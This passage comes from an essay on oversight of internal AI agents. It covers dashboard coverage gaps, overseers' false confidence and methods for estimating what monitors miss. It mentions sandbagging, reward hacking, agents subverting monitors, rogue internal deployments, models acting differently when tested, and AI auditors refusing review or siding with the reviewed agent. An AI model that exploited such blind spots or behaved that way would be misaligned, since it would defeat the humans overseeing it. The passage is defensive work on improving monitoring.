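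The students at least had a box for everything else, and a reminder that the list was incomplete. Dashboards often have neither.

### Why people allow too little for what is missing

Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. The first is availability, since people judge a cause to be common if it comes to mind easily, and a cause that is not on the page is less likely to come to mind. The second is ambiguity about the categories. Someone who sees no battery branch might reasonably count a flat battery under "starting system", so a low figure for "other" would not really be a mistake. The third is credibility, meaning that people trust whoever drew the diagram to have included everything important.

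To separate these explanations, the researchers varied the credibility of the story behind the diagram. They also observed separately which causes people could think of and how they sorted causes into categories. They concluded that availability was a broad threat to estimates of this kind, and that ambiguity increased the problem when a designer could not remove it. Credibility explained none of the shortfall, although participants had clear ideas about what a credible diagram should contain.

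If Russo and Kolzow are right, people can overlook missing causes without any special trust in the list. False confidence in dashboards may therefore not depend on overseers trusting the people who built them, although that is the most natural explanation. A general warning to be sceptical might then do little good, because it would not remind anyone of the billing server. Still, an engineer who has relied on a company's dashboard for two years may trust it much more than a volunteer trusts a diagram in an experiment, so trust could matter more at work.

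*Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005) offers a rival explanation, which is that people start by giving every listed category an equal share, then adjust too little towards what they believe. Each category would start at about 14 percent in a list of seven and at 25 percent in a list of four. Five studies found estimates biased towards equal shares. The bias was smaller among people who knew more about the subject, which fits the mechanics' better performance. But even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

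However, equal shares cannot fully explain the car results. Someone who started at 25 percent and moved too little towards 46.8 would end up between the two, but all three groups with shortened diagrams gave "other" less than 25 percent on average. They seem to have adjusted in the wrong direction, which makes sense if they thought that little was missing. Availability would explain that, and both accounts can be partly right.

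Later evidence for the equal-shares effect is reasonably good. *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty* reports a preregistered replication of related experiments, in which the researchers set their criteria for success in advance. They judged the replication mostly successful, but the effects were weaker than in the original, and two of the original results did not replicate consistently.

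How a designer groups the listed items also affects how important they seem. According to Decisions and Designs' *Advanced Decision Technology Program Annual Progress Report* (1977), which summarised the car research for the American defence department, people gave a branch more importance when the diagram split it into two. A dashboard that shows one agent's file errors and network errors in separate panels could therefore make that agent seem more troublesome than one whose errors share a panel.

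Adding detail to the diagram had relatively little effect on people's judgements. This is slight evidence against the idea that detail makes a display look complete, which seemed plausible for the military maps in Iraq. But the result may not apply to those maps, because a live map with thousands of moving vehicles is very different from a paper diagram with extra causes.

### What people learn from a selective feed

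Like a feed of alerts, a newspaper reports only events that pass some threshold of interest. Slovic and colleagues describe how students and members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation, estimated the number of deaths from 41 causes. A related study counted how often two newspapers on opposite coasts of the United States reported each cause.

The estimates closely followed the newspapers, with a correlation of about 0.70 between estimated deaths and reported deaths (1 would be a perfect match). After the researchers controlled for how common each cause was, the correlations were 0.89 for one newspaper and 0.85 for the other.

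Homicide and suicide are a good example:

| | Homicide | Suicide |
|---|---|---|
| Actual deaths a year | 18,860 | 24,600 |
| Participants' estimate | 5,582 | 4,679 |
| Articles in the Oregon newspaper | 329 | 36 |
| Articles in the Massachusetts newspaper | 199 | 20 |

Suicide killed more people than homicide, but two newspapers each published roughly ten times as many articles about homicide as about suicide. In a follow-up experiment, 30 percent of respondents gave odds of more than 50 to 1 that homicide was more common.

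The newspapers may not have caused the error. Slovic and colleagues point out that public opinion also influences what journalists cover, and people learn about deaths from many other places. But they plausibly suggest that people perceived the information they received fairly accurately, and that the information was misleading. Overseers could make the same mistake with a monitor that detects misused passwords well and false reports poorly. After a few months of password alerts, they might be certain that misused passwords were the bigger problem.

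The same follow-up measured calibration directly. Sixty-six people judged which of two causes of death was more common and gave the odds that they were right. At odds of 100 to 1, a well-calibrated person would be right 99 percent of the time, but participants were right only 73 percent. At odds of a million to one or more, they were right 90 percent of the time.

The researchers then gave 40 other people a 20-minute lecture on probability, odds and calibration before the test. The lecture helped somewhat, but participants still gave odds of 50 to 1 or higher on about a third of the questions and were right on only 83 percent of those. The researchers think a key reason for such certainty is that people do not notice the shaky assumptions behind what they know. Most participants were also eager to bet on their answers and lost considerable sums, which the researchers later gave back.

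### Deciding with half the facts

*The illusion of information adequacy* (Gehlbach, Robinson and Fletcher, 2024) examines how people judge a situation when they have only part of the relevant information. In a preregistered study, 1,261 people responded to a hypothetical scenario. The control group received all the information, while the others received about half.

"The Illusion of Information Adequacy" argues that people rarely stop to consider what they might not know, and so assume that the facts they have are enough to understand the situation. The paper relates this illusion to naive realism, the tendency to treat one's own view of a situation as the objective truth.

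An overseer whose dashboard covers half of a company's agents is in a similar position. The students with the shortened diagram underestimated a quantity they were asked about, but an overseer may never think to ask how much activity is missing.

Findings from hypothetical scenarios may not fully apply to overseers, who can often look for more information, whereas a person reading a scenario has no server to inspect and nobody to call. Feeling well enough informed with half the facts is also not a mistake if the other half would not have changed the decision. An engineer who sees an agent deleting customer records does not need complete logs before stopping it, but missing logs are much more dangerous when the decision is to do nothing.

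### Thirty-six people and a coding agent

The experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues is closer to the actual work of supervising AI. Each participant's screen showed a code editor, the agent's replies, a panel for running the code on their own examples, and the results of automatic checks. Participants could reopen the full list of requirements at any time. The agent edited the file directly.

Participants completed two rounds of three tasks. In each round, one program was correct, one failed visibly and one had a silent defect, in an order that varied between participants. Participants had to pass the checks before submitting their work, although they were warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

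Participants fixed the defect in 28 of the 71 usable silent-defect tasks. They handed in 34 of the other 43 (79 percent) with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. The count of usable tasks leaves out one because the participant did nothing on their last silent-defect task.

The researchers also traced what people had done before handing in the work. The 43 failures divide as follows:

| How far the checking got | Tasks |
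|---|---|
| The participant relied on the required checks alone | 6 |
| The participant checked in a general way, such as by rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| The participant tested a specific risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| The participant produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| The participant recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In the 34 tasks in the first three rows, participants never produced evidence that could have revealed the defect, although they made some effort in most of them. These were not necessarily the same 34 tasks with high confidence.

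For example, one task was to calculate how much a member owed from a list of approved, refunded and cancelled charges. The agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge would not necessarily expose this error. A participant who entered a charge and an equal refund would have expected a balance of zero and seen that the code was wrong.

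Two participants' comments show the difference between accepting that tests passed and asking what they cover. One said that when the tests and checks passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." The other noticed that the supplied example did not test a requirement to ignore capitalization, tested that requirement, and found that the code failed. Others asked the agent to check its own work or write the tests. That can help, but only if the person understands which requirements the tests leave out.

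Unlike the people given the shortened car diagrams, participants in the coding study had all the information they needed, because the code and the requirements were on the screen. So the study is evidence that people read too much into a passing result, but only indirect evidence about how they would handle missing records. An overseer whose logs never arrived couldn't run the equivalent of the refund test.

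### Better work, much the same confidence

Before starting the second round, participants saw how their first three programs had done. They then fixed 18 of 35 silent defects, compared with 10 of 36 in the first round. They also recognised the defect in 19 tasks, up from 11, although they went beyond the required checks at nearly the same rate in both rounds (about 92 percent of tasks in the first and 91 percent in the second).

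Average confidence on these tasks hardly changed, falling from 4.17 to 4.09. In the second round, it was 4.22 for fixed defects and 3.94 for unfixed ones. A manager with only these ratings could not have picked out the faulty programs.

The improvement may have come from practice, from seeing the results or from suspicion. One participant who had failed a task thought "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more carefully. Someone supervising an agent at work usually has less reason to expect a trap, so the first round may better reflect ordinary conditions.

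Participants rated their confidence out of 5, and a 4 doesn't mean they expected to be right 80 percent of the time, so the study can't measure calibration as exactly as the betting odds did. The success rate also depended heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants fixed 8 percent of the defects in the hardest task and 75 percent in the easiest. One participant said the tasks felt unimportant and not worth more effort. The confidence ratings still aren't reassuring, but because of these limitations, 79 percent is not an estimate of how often working programmers are confidently wrong.

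The researchers looked for other signs of good supervision. When participants fixed a defect, they had spent 62 percent of the time without typing, compared with 43 percent when they missed it. They may have been reading or thinking. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish the two outcomes, so a company would learn very little by judging its overseers on how much they click. Heart and breathing measurements from a watch did not distinguish the outcomes either, and eye movements were not a reliable guide. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who seldom did.

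Participants did much better directly after a visible failure than when a correct task came in between, which could mean that one success is enough to relax people again. But the second group had only 11 tasks, and two more catches would have raised its rate from 9 to 27 percent. Dissanayake and colleagues reasonably call the result suggestive.

Participants supervised one agent on one task at a time rather than monitoring a combined dashboard, and none had to judge whether any runs were missing from the screen.

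### How developers supervise agents at work

Field research can show what people rely on outside experiments. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who used software agents at work, 12 of them daily. Most had at least seven years of programming experience.

These developers set limits before giving an agent its instructions, planned the work with it, watched it as it ran and reviewed the results afterwards. A display of completed runs helps only with the review. The limits and the plan may matter just as much, because a developer who has blocked an agent from the customer database has less need to watch for it there.

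Developers found the agents' code hard to review, partly because it was difficult to follow. Some coped by treating test results as a guarantee that the code was correct. Several participants in the coding experiment did much the same, despite an explicit warning against it. Dhanorkar and colleagues conclude that developers aim for efficient rather than perfect oversight.

Relying on tests instead of reading every line is often sensible, since an agent would be of little use if reading its code took longer than writing it. A developer can also rely on tests without believing that they catch everything, and interviews alone can't show how many defects were missed this way. The sample was narrow, since 12 of the 17 developers worked at Microsoft, as did the researchers. Developers elsewhere were reluctant to take part, partly because of confidentiality agreements, but the five who did described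 similar experiences.

The AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment described similar habits. One examined an agent's work at first but stopped once the agent seemed to be doing a good job. Another rarely looked at what an agent was doing unless something had gone wrong. People who work this way look only when some signal prompts them to.

Several of these users knew they were checking less and had decided the task didn't deserve more. Others noticed only afterwards. One said that when really busy, "I might not even realize that I am doing it". Another became more careful after an AI cited an article that did not exist. So the same person may check less on purpose in one task and without realizing it in another, and a single survey question about trust wouldn't distinguish between the two.

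### One screen or several

None of these studies compared people using a combined screen with people using separate screens for the same records, so they don't measure how much combining the records adds to an overseer's confidence. The redesigned interface that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested also showed the work of a single agent.

The car experiments suggest that such a comparison would probably find overseers thinking of the billing server less often, and attributing fewer problems to it, when a combined dashboard merges its runs into a company-wide total. The server would then have no label on the screen, much as the battery had no branch on the shortened diagram. Separate screens would keep the label in view even when the server's records stopped arriving.

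Separate screens would not help people notice a server that nobody had ever connected, because it would have no screen either. Six screens might also make a minor email agent seem as important as the agents that handle payments, if people give extra weight to whatever has its own category.

Researchers could test this with the students' task. They would first choose the 100 problems for last month and remove some systems' records. Overseers would then divide the problems among the company's systems, with a final box for anything the display did not show. If the combined-screen group put fewer problems in that box than the other group did, or fewer under systems whose labels had disappeared, the merging would be the cause.

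## Measuring and displaying what the monitors miss

The students who saw the shortened car diagram had to guess how much it left out. A company can often do better than guess at what its monitors miss, but no single method works for every gap. For instance, reading more records reveals nothing about runs that were never recorded.

### An independent list of agent runs

To calculate coverage, a company needs a list of its agent runs from a source other than the monitors. Computing bills can supply one. Every request to a large model uses processor time that someone pays for, so the request appears on the bill even if its record never reached a monitor. Access records can supply another, because an agent usually needs an account or a key to open a database.

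Suppose one month's bill lists 5 million requests from agents, and the monitors received 4.6 million records. Comparing the totals gives coverage of 92 percent. Engineers then match the two lists by request number and find that 50,000 of the records are duplicates. Only 4.55 million requests have a match, so coverage is 91 percent and the monitors missed 450,000 requests. If 430,000 of those came from one team's test servers, the engineers can start by checking those servers.

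The comparison is of little use if both lists come from the same source. If a company calculates its bills from the log that feeds the monitors, a server that stops writing to that log disappears from both lists. Some agents, such as one running a downloaded model on a developer's laptop, appear on no bill. Access records might show that agent opening a company database, though perhaps under the developer's name. Such figures can be rough, as the wide range in METR's estimate for OpenAI shows.

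Most of the work is in the initial setup. Each run needs an ID number that appears in the bill, the logs and the monitor's records, and engineers may have to change older tools to add it.

### Signals that should keep arriving

A monthly comparison can take weeks to reveal that a feed has stopped. To catch this sooner, each source can send a short signal, called a heartbeat, every minute, and a separate program can raise an alarm when the signals stop. FirstEnergy had no such check when its alarm program stalled in 2003.

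The program should raise an alarm only after several signals in a row are missing from the same source. Suppose 200 sources each send 1,440 signals a day, and 1 percent of signals are lost by chance. Raising an alarm for every lost signal would produce 2,880 false alarms a day. Waiting until three in a row are missing cuts this to about two a week and delays a real alarm by only a couple of minutes. In practice, signals from different sources are often lost at the same time, because one network fault can cut off dozens of sources. The program should report that as a single fault.

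A heartbeat signal may show only that a machine is switched on. FirstEnergy's computer staff saw every expected process running while the alarm program was still frozen. A better check is to insert a harmless test record at the source and see whether it passes through the logging and the monitor and triggers a test alert. This check might not have exposed the COVID-19 cases missing from England's count in 2020, because most records were still getting through. Comparing the number of records sent with the number loaded probably would have exposed them.

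The dashboard then has to show what these checks find. A made-up display for one morning could look like this:

| Source | Runs on the independent list | Runs with records received | Latest record | State |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | 6,000 | 5,994 | 1 minute ago | Normal |
| Training and tests | 4,000 | 1,100 | 2 minutes ago | Partly unseen |
| Billing server | 300 | 0 | 7 hours ago | Unknown |
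| Staff laptops | No list | 41 | 3 minutes ago | Unknown |

"Normal" means that records are arriving as expected and no monitor has flagged anything serious. The billing server is "unknown" because no records are arriving from it. The laptops' records are arriving, but the laptops are also "unknown" because nobody can say whether the 41 runs covered are nearly all of their runs or a tenth of them. The age of the latest record matters because a figure that was right at midnight may be out of date by seven in the morning and still look current.

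### Random audits and the rule of three

Unlike the above, a random audit can show whether a monitor missed something in the records it did receive. However, human reviewers at AI companies usually examine what the monitors flag, according to GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*.

Many audits will find nothing, and people easily read too much into that. If a share *p* of all runs is harmful, the chance that *n* randomly chosen runs include no harmful ones is

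*(1 − p)ⁿ*

If an audit of *n* randomly chosen runs finds no harmful ones, the true rate of harmful runs could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*, at 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs with no harm found, the rate could still be about 1 percent, because at that rate about one such audit in 20 would find nothing (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A company with 100,000 runs could therefore have as many as about 1,000 harmful ones.

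If each run takes 20 minutes to read, an audit of 300 runs takes 100 hours. An audit of 3,000 would lower the limit to about 100 harmful runs, but it would take 1,000 hours.

As with OpenAI's top-level alerts, imperfect recall raises the limit. If the auditor recognises 80 percent of harmful runs, the limit rises to 1,250 in 100,000. This limit is for the whole company, and the rate for one kind of work could be higher. If 4,000 of the 100,000 runs are cybersecurity tests, a random sample of 300 will include about 12 of them. Even if the auditor finds no harmful runs among those 12, the rate among cybersecurity tests could be as high as 22 percent, so risky work needs its own sample.

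### Using AI auditors

AI can help review agent transcripts. Hall and Thompson tested several models on transcripts that people had already labelled. At a threshold that flagged 5 percent of benign transcripts, the best models caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80 percent of the sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do.

Suppose 30 of 3,000 randomly chosen runs involve sandbagging. An AI auditor with those error rates would flag 24 of them, along with about 149 runs without sandbagging. People would need about 58 hours to read these 173 runs, instead of having to read all 3,000, and they could divide the 24 confirmed cases by 0.8 to estimate the true number. But the auditor would miss six cases, so it would be a poor choice for someone who had to find all 30. Hall and Thompson similarly think AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common bad behaviour is, but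 not yet feasible where it's very important to catch nearly every case.

The correction depends on knowing the auditor's recall. Researchers typically produced the sandbagging transcripts by telling models to sabotage their tasks, then editing those instructions out of the models' reasoning. An agent that sandbags unprompted might be harder to detect. If recall were only 40 percent, 24 confirmed cases would imply a total of 60, not 30.

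Two models, Fable 5 and Opus 5, refused to classify the transcripts. A company that uses AI auditors should count a refusal as "not examined", because a program that only counts warnings would treat it as a clean result. In its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, METR reported that GPT-5.6 Sol often accepted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reviewing. People therefore need to read some of the runs that the AI auditor cleared.

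### Planted cases and replays

Serious problems may be too rare for a random audit to find. Staff can instead plant test cases whose right answer they already know. They might insert an invented record of a misused password into the feed, which tests the monitor and everything after it. Or they could have a test agent log in with a dummy account, which tests the logging too. If they follow the case to the end, they also learn who received the alert and whether that person would have stopped the run.

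If the monitor flags 40 of 50 planted cases, its recall on that kind of case is about 80 percent, with a plausible range of 67 to 89 percent. Its recall could be much lower on problems that nobody thought to plant.

A model that takes part in such a test may also notice the test and behave differently. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives this as one reason tests on finished models are not enough. Inserting an invented record avoids this problem with the agent, though an AI monitor might still notice that the record looks artificial. Planted cases also take up responders' time, and staff have to label them afterwards so they don't inflate the count of real problems.

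In a replay, engineers run the current monitor on the record of a real incident to see whether, and how early, it raises an alert. After its long-running model failed in ways that existing tests had missed, OpenAI used those failures to build new tests. Real incidents include details that a test designer might never think of, but there are few of them, and if engineers adjusted the monitor after an incident, replaying that incident is not a fair test. OpenAI's comparison of its August monitors with the July break-in may have had this problem. A company could reserve some incident records for testing and keep them from the people who tune its monitors.

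### Estimating the total from two finders

Planted cases show how a monitor handles known problems. If two reviewers or monitors have searched the same activity independently, a company can also estimate how many real problems both missed.

Suppose a monitor finds 40 problems and a team of auditors finds 25, and ten problems appear on both lists. The monitor found ten of the auditors' 25, or 40 percent. If it finds 40 percent of all problems, its own 40 imply a total of 100. As a formula,

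*estimated total = (first finder's count × second finder's count) ÷ number found by both = 40 × 25 ÷ 10 = 100*

Together they found 55 different problems (40 + 25 − 10), so an estimated 45 remain unfound.

The estimate assumes that a problem the monitor finds is no easier than average for the auditors. Usually it will be easier, because some problems are conspicuous to everyone. In another made-up case, there are really 200 problems, 50 of them conspicuous and 150 subtle:

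| | Problems | Monitor finds | Auditors find | Expected on both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conspicuous | 50 | 30 | 15 | 9.0 |
| Subtle | 150 | 10 | 10 | 0.7 |
| **Total** | **200** | **40** | **25** | **9.7** |

The counts are almost the same as before, so the formula again gives a total of about 100. But about 145 problems remain unfound, rather than the 45 that the estimate implies. In the extreme case, neither finder can detect a certain kind of problem, and the estimate stays the same however many of those problems exist.

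The estimate can also be too high. This happens if the monitor mostly finds problems on servers and the auditors mostly look at laptops, because their lists will have little in common. In monitoring, though, shared blind spots are the greater worry, especially when both finders are AI models or both read the agent's own account of its work.

A good second method for finding failures uses different evidence from the first. For example, OpenAI has described using a reasoning model to look for signs in people's reactions that a model failed them, even when they haven't consciously noticed. A monitor that checks the agent's commands could miss some of those cases. But this method can't find failures in a nightly billing job that nobody is watching, because there are no reactions to examine.

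### How much OpenAI's tests establish

In March 2026 OpenAI said that its coding monitor had flagged every case that employees had reported on their own, as well as others. The two-finder formula estimates the total number of cases from the overlap between two lists. Because the monitor's list includes all of the employees' cases, the estimated total equals the monitor's own count, and the estimated number of missed cases is zero.

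That conclusion is too strong, partly because a monitor that misses many cases could still flag every reported one by chance. If employees had reported ten cases, a monitor with 74 percent recall would have had about a 5 percent chance of flagging all ten. With 50 reports, a monitor would need about 94 percent recall to have the same chance. So flagging "every case" could be weak or fairly strong evidence of high recall, depending on the number of reports.

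Employees also tend to report what they can see, such as a deleted file or a strange message, and a monitor that reads the whole session should catch those cases relatively easily. Employees and the monitor could both miss misbehaviour that an agent had hidden well, and the monitor's result would look just as good. Still, the comparison was worth making, because a monitor that missed what users had noticed would have been seriously faulty.

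By October OpenAI had added more demanding checks. It lists tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people look for weaknesses in the monitoring. Recorded incidents and simulated attacks have known answers, so tests on them can measure recall for the kinds of behaviour they include. Audits cover what agents are doing now, which may include behaviour nobody has thought to simulate.

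To interpret an audit, a reader needs to know how many runs the auditors examined, how they chose them and what share of problems they would recognise. In the earlier example, if careful auditors found nothing harmful in the random sample of 4,900 from the 98,000 unflagged runs, up to about 60 of the 98,000 could still be harmful.

### Claims for outsiders to check

The body counts in Vietnam were unreliable partly because units reported their own results, and a company that assesses its own monitors has a similar conflict of interest. Apollo Research, a safety lab that studies whether AI models secretly work against their developers, wants outside evaluators to work inside AI companies. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) gives these evaluators the job of verifying or falsifying a developer's specific safety claims.

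*Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) proposes six such claims for monitoring. The first is that monitors "are deployed across all internal deployment contexts." The second is that monitors would detect a rogue internal deployment, meaning an AI system running inside the company outside its developers' control. The third is that the monitors are trusted, which matters because developers often build them from their own internal models. The claims concern whether anyone would notice an agent subverting a monitor and disclose the incident properly. They don't cover sandboxes or other means of containing an agent.

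It makes sense to put coverage first, because the second claim can't be true of activity that no monitor covers. As worded, the coverage claim is false if even one context is unmonitored, and the July tests at OpenAI would have qualified. But a verdict of "false" would not distinguish one unmonitored laptop from half of all training runs, so evaluators should also report what share of each kind of work is monitored.

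OpenAI has agreed to a first trial in which six Apollo Research staff will work inside the company for four months, with limits on what they can access, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims they will assess. None is about monitoring coverage, but one is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. The evaluators can hardly verify that claim without establishing how much internal use the monitors covered.

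Under the terms of publication, OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. It can publish something it learned from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can say that OpenAI declined. These rules give a written report the equivalent of a dashboard's "unknown" state, because readers can see that something is missing even if they can't see what.

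METR will separately look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that existing tests and monitors may have missed. That would make it a second finder, though its evidence will include OpenAI's monitoring records. Mowshowitz welcomes the agreements but points out that they fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* goes further and recommends continuous assessment of internal agent monitoring, with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The evaluators will need a lot of staff time and access to sensitive systems, and it is too early to know what they will find.

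### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants, but most coding agents that a company uses internally would fall outside the category. The overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limitations, watch for anomalies, remain aware that people tend to rely too much on a machine's output, and override or stop the system. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

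*Challenges of Human Oversight*, by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, summarises a talk in which the legal scholar Anne Lauber-Rönsberg notes that the Act specifies little about technical design. The developer decides which measures are appropriate, and the organisation using the system may have to carry out some of them. Under Article 26, that organisation must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

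These duties do not apply yet because an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws.

Article 14 does not require anyone to disclose monitoring coverage. A lawyer could argue that overseers who don't know that half the records are missing cannot properly watch for anomalies. But the article refers to the limitations of the AI system, and a gap in a separately purchased dashboard is not obviously one of them. Technical standards could settle the matter by requiring a coverage figure. Lauber-Rönsberg lists the drafting of such standards and the oversight of more autonomous agents among the open questions.

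The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, warns in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) against assuming that human operators will inevitably detect anomalies. It offers this as practical guidance, not as an interpretation of the law.

### The drawbacks of showing gaps

Nobody can take in 200 sources at a glance, so the display could collapse all the sources in a normal state into one line and list only the others. Sources that nobody has connected need a permanent row, though, because otherwise they will never appear and overseers may forget about them.

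Every new check also produces false alarms. The heartbeat example produces about two a week, which is tolerable, but a company that adds count comparisons, test records and audits could get many more. Most of these alarms should go to the engineers who maintain the feeds. The overseer needs to see the change to "unknown", but should be paged at night only if the silent source runs dangerous work.

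A more serious objection is that an estimate such as "45 problems remain unfound" seems more precise than it is. With only ten problems on both lists, the total number of problems could easily be anywhere from about 60 to 140, even if the finders were independent. If they share a blind spot, it could be well above 140. An overseer who sees only the single number may become more confident than one who sees no estimate. Two-finder estimates therefore belong in a periodic report that gives the range and the assumptions. The main screen can show simpler facts, such as which feeds are sending no data and for how long.

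Coverage can also become a target. If managers reward a team for reaching 99 percent, the team can get there by forwarding thousands of harmless email jobs or by deciding that test runs don't count. MACV similarly lowered its total for enemy strength by leaving out the militias. To make this harder, someone outside the monitoring team should define which runs count, and the chart should mark the date of any change to the definition. Recall on planted cases will also rise without any real improvement if engineers tune the monitor to a fixed set of cases.

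A list of unmonitored systems is sensitive because it could help someone misuse them. The company can restrict the list to the people who need it and show everyone else only the overall share of systems that are unmonitored.

None of these objections justifies showing a dead feed as green. But they suggest starting with the independent list and the "unknown" state, which take fairly little work and need few assumptions, before adding estimates that are easier to misread.

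### Tests of overseers' confidence

These methods can measure gaps in monitoring, but showing overseers the results may not make their confidence more accurate. Only one remedy of this general kind has been tested directly with people supervising AI agents. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, participants who saw how their earlier programs had turned out caught more defects afterwards, but their average confidence hardly changed.

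In the car experiments, the box for "other" problems and the written reminder were not enough to correct people's estimates, so a label alone, such as a grey panel marked "unknown", may not be enough either. A figure such as "300 runs unseen" may work better because it leaves less to guess, but neither those experiments nor the coding study tested one.

Other common advice has similar gaps in its evidence. EDPS recommends that automated systems show how confident they are in each output. It cites an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions and became significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. As the guidance describes it, the experiment demonstrated the problem, and showing confidence levels was only suggested as a safeguard. Langer and colleagues report that researchers discussed comparing oversight designs directly, including interfaces.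 Planted cases would suit such a comparison because the researchers would know exactly how many problems each screen failed to show.
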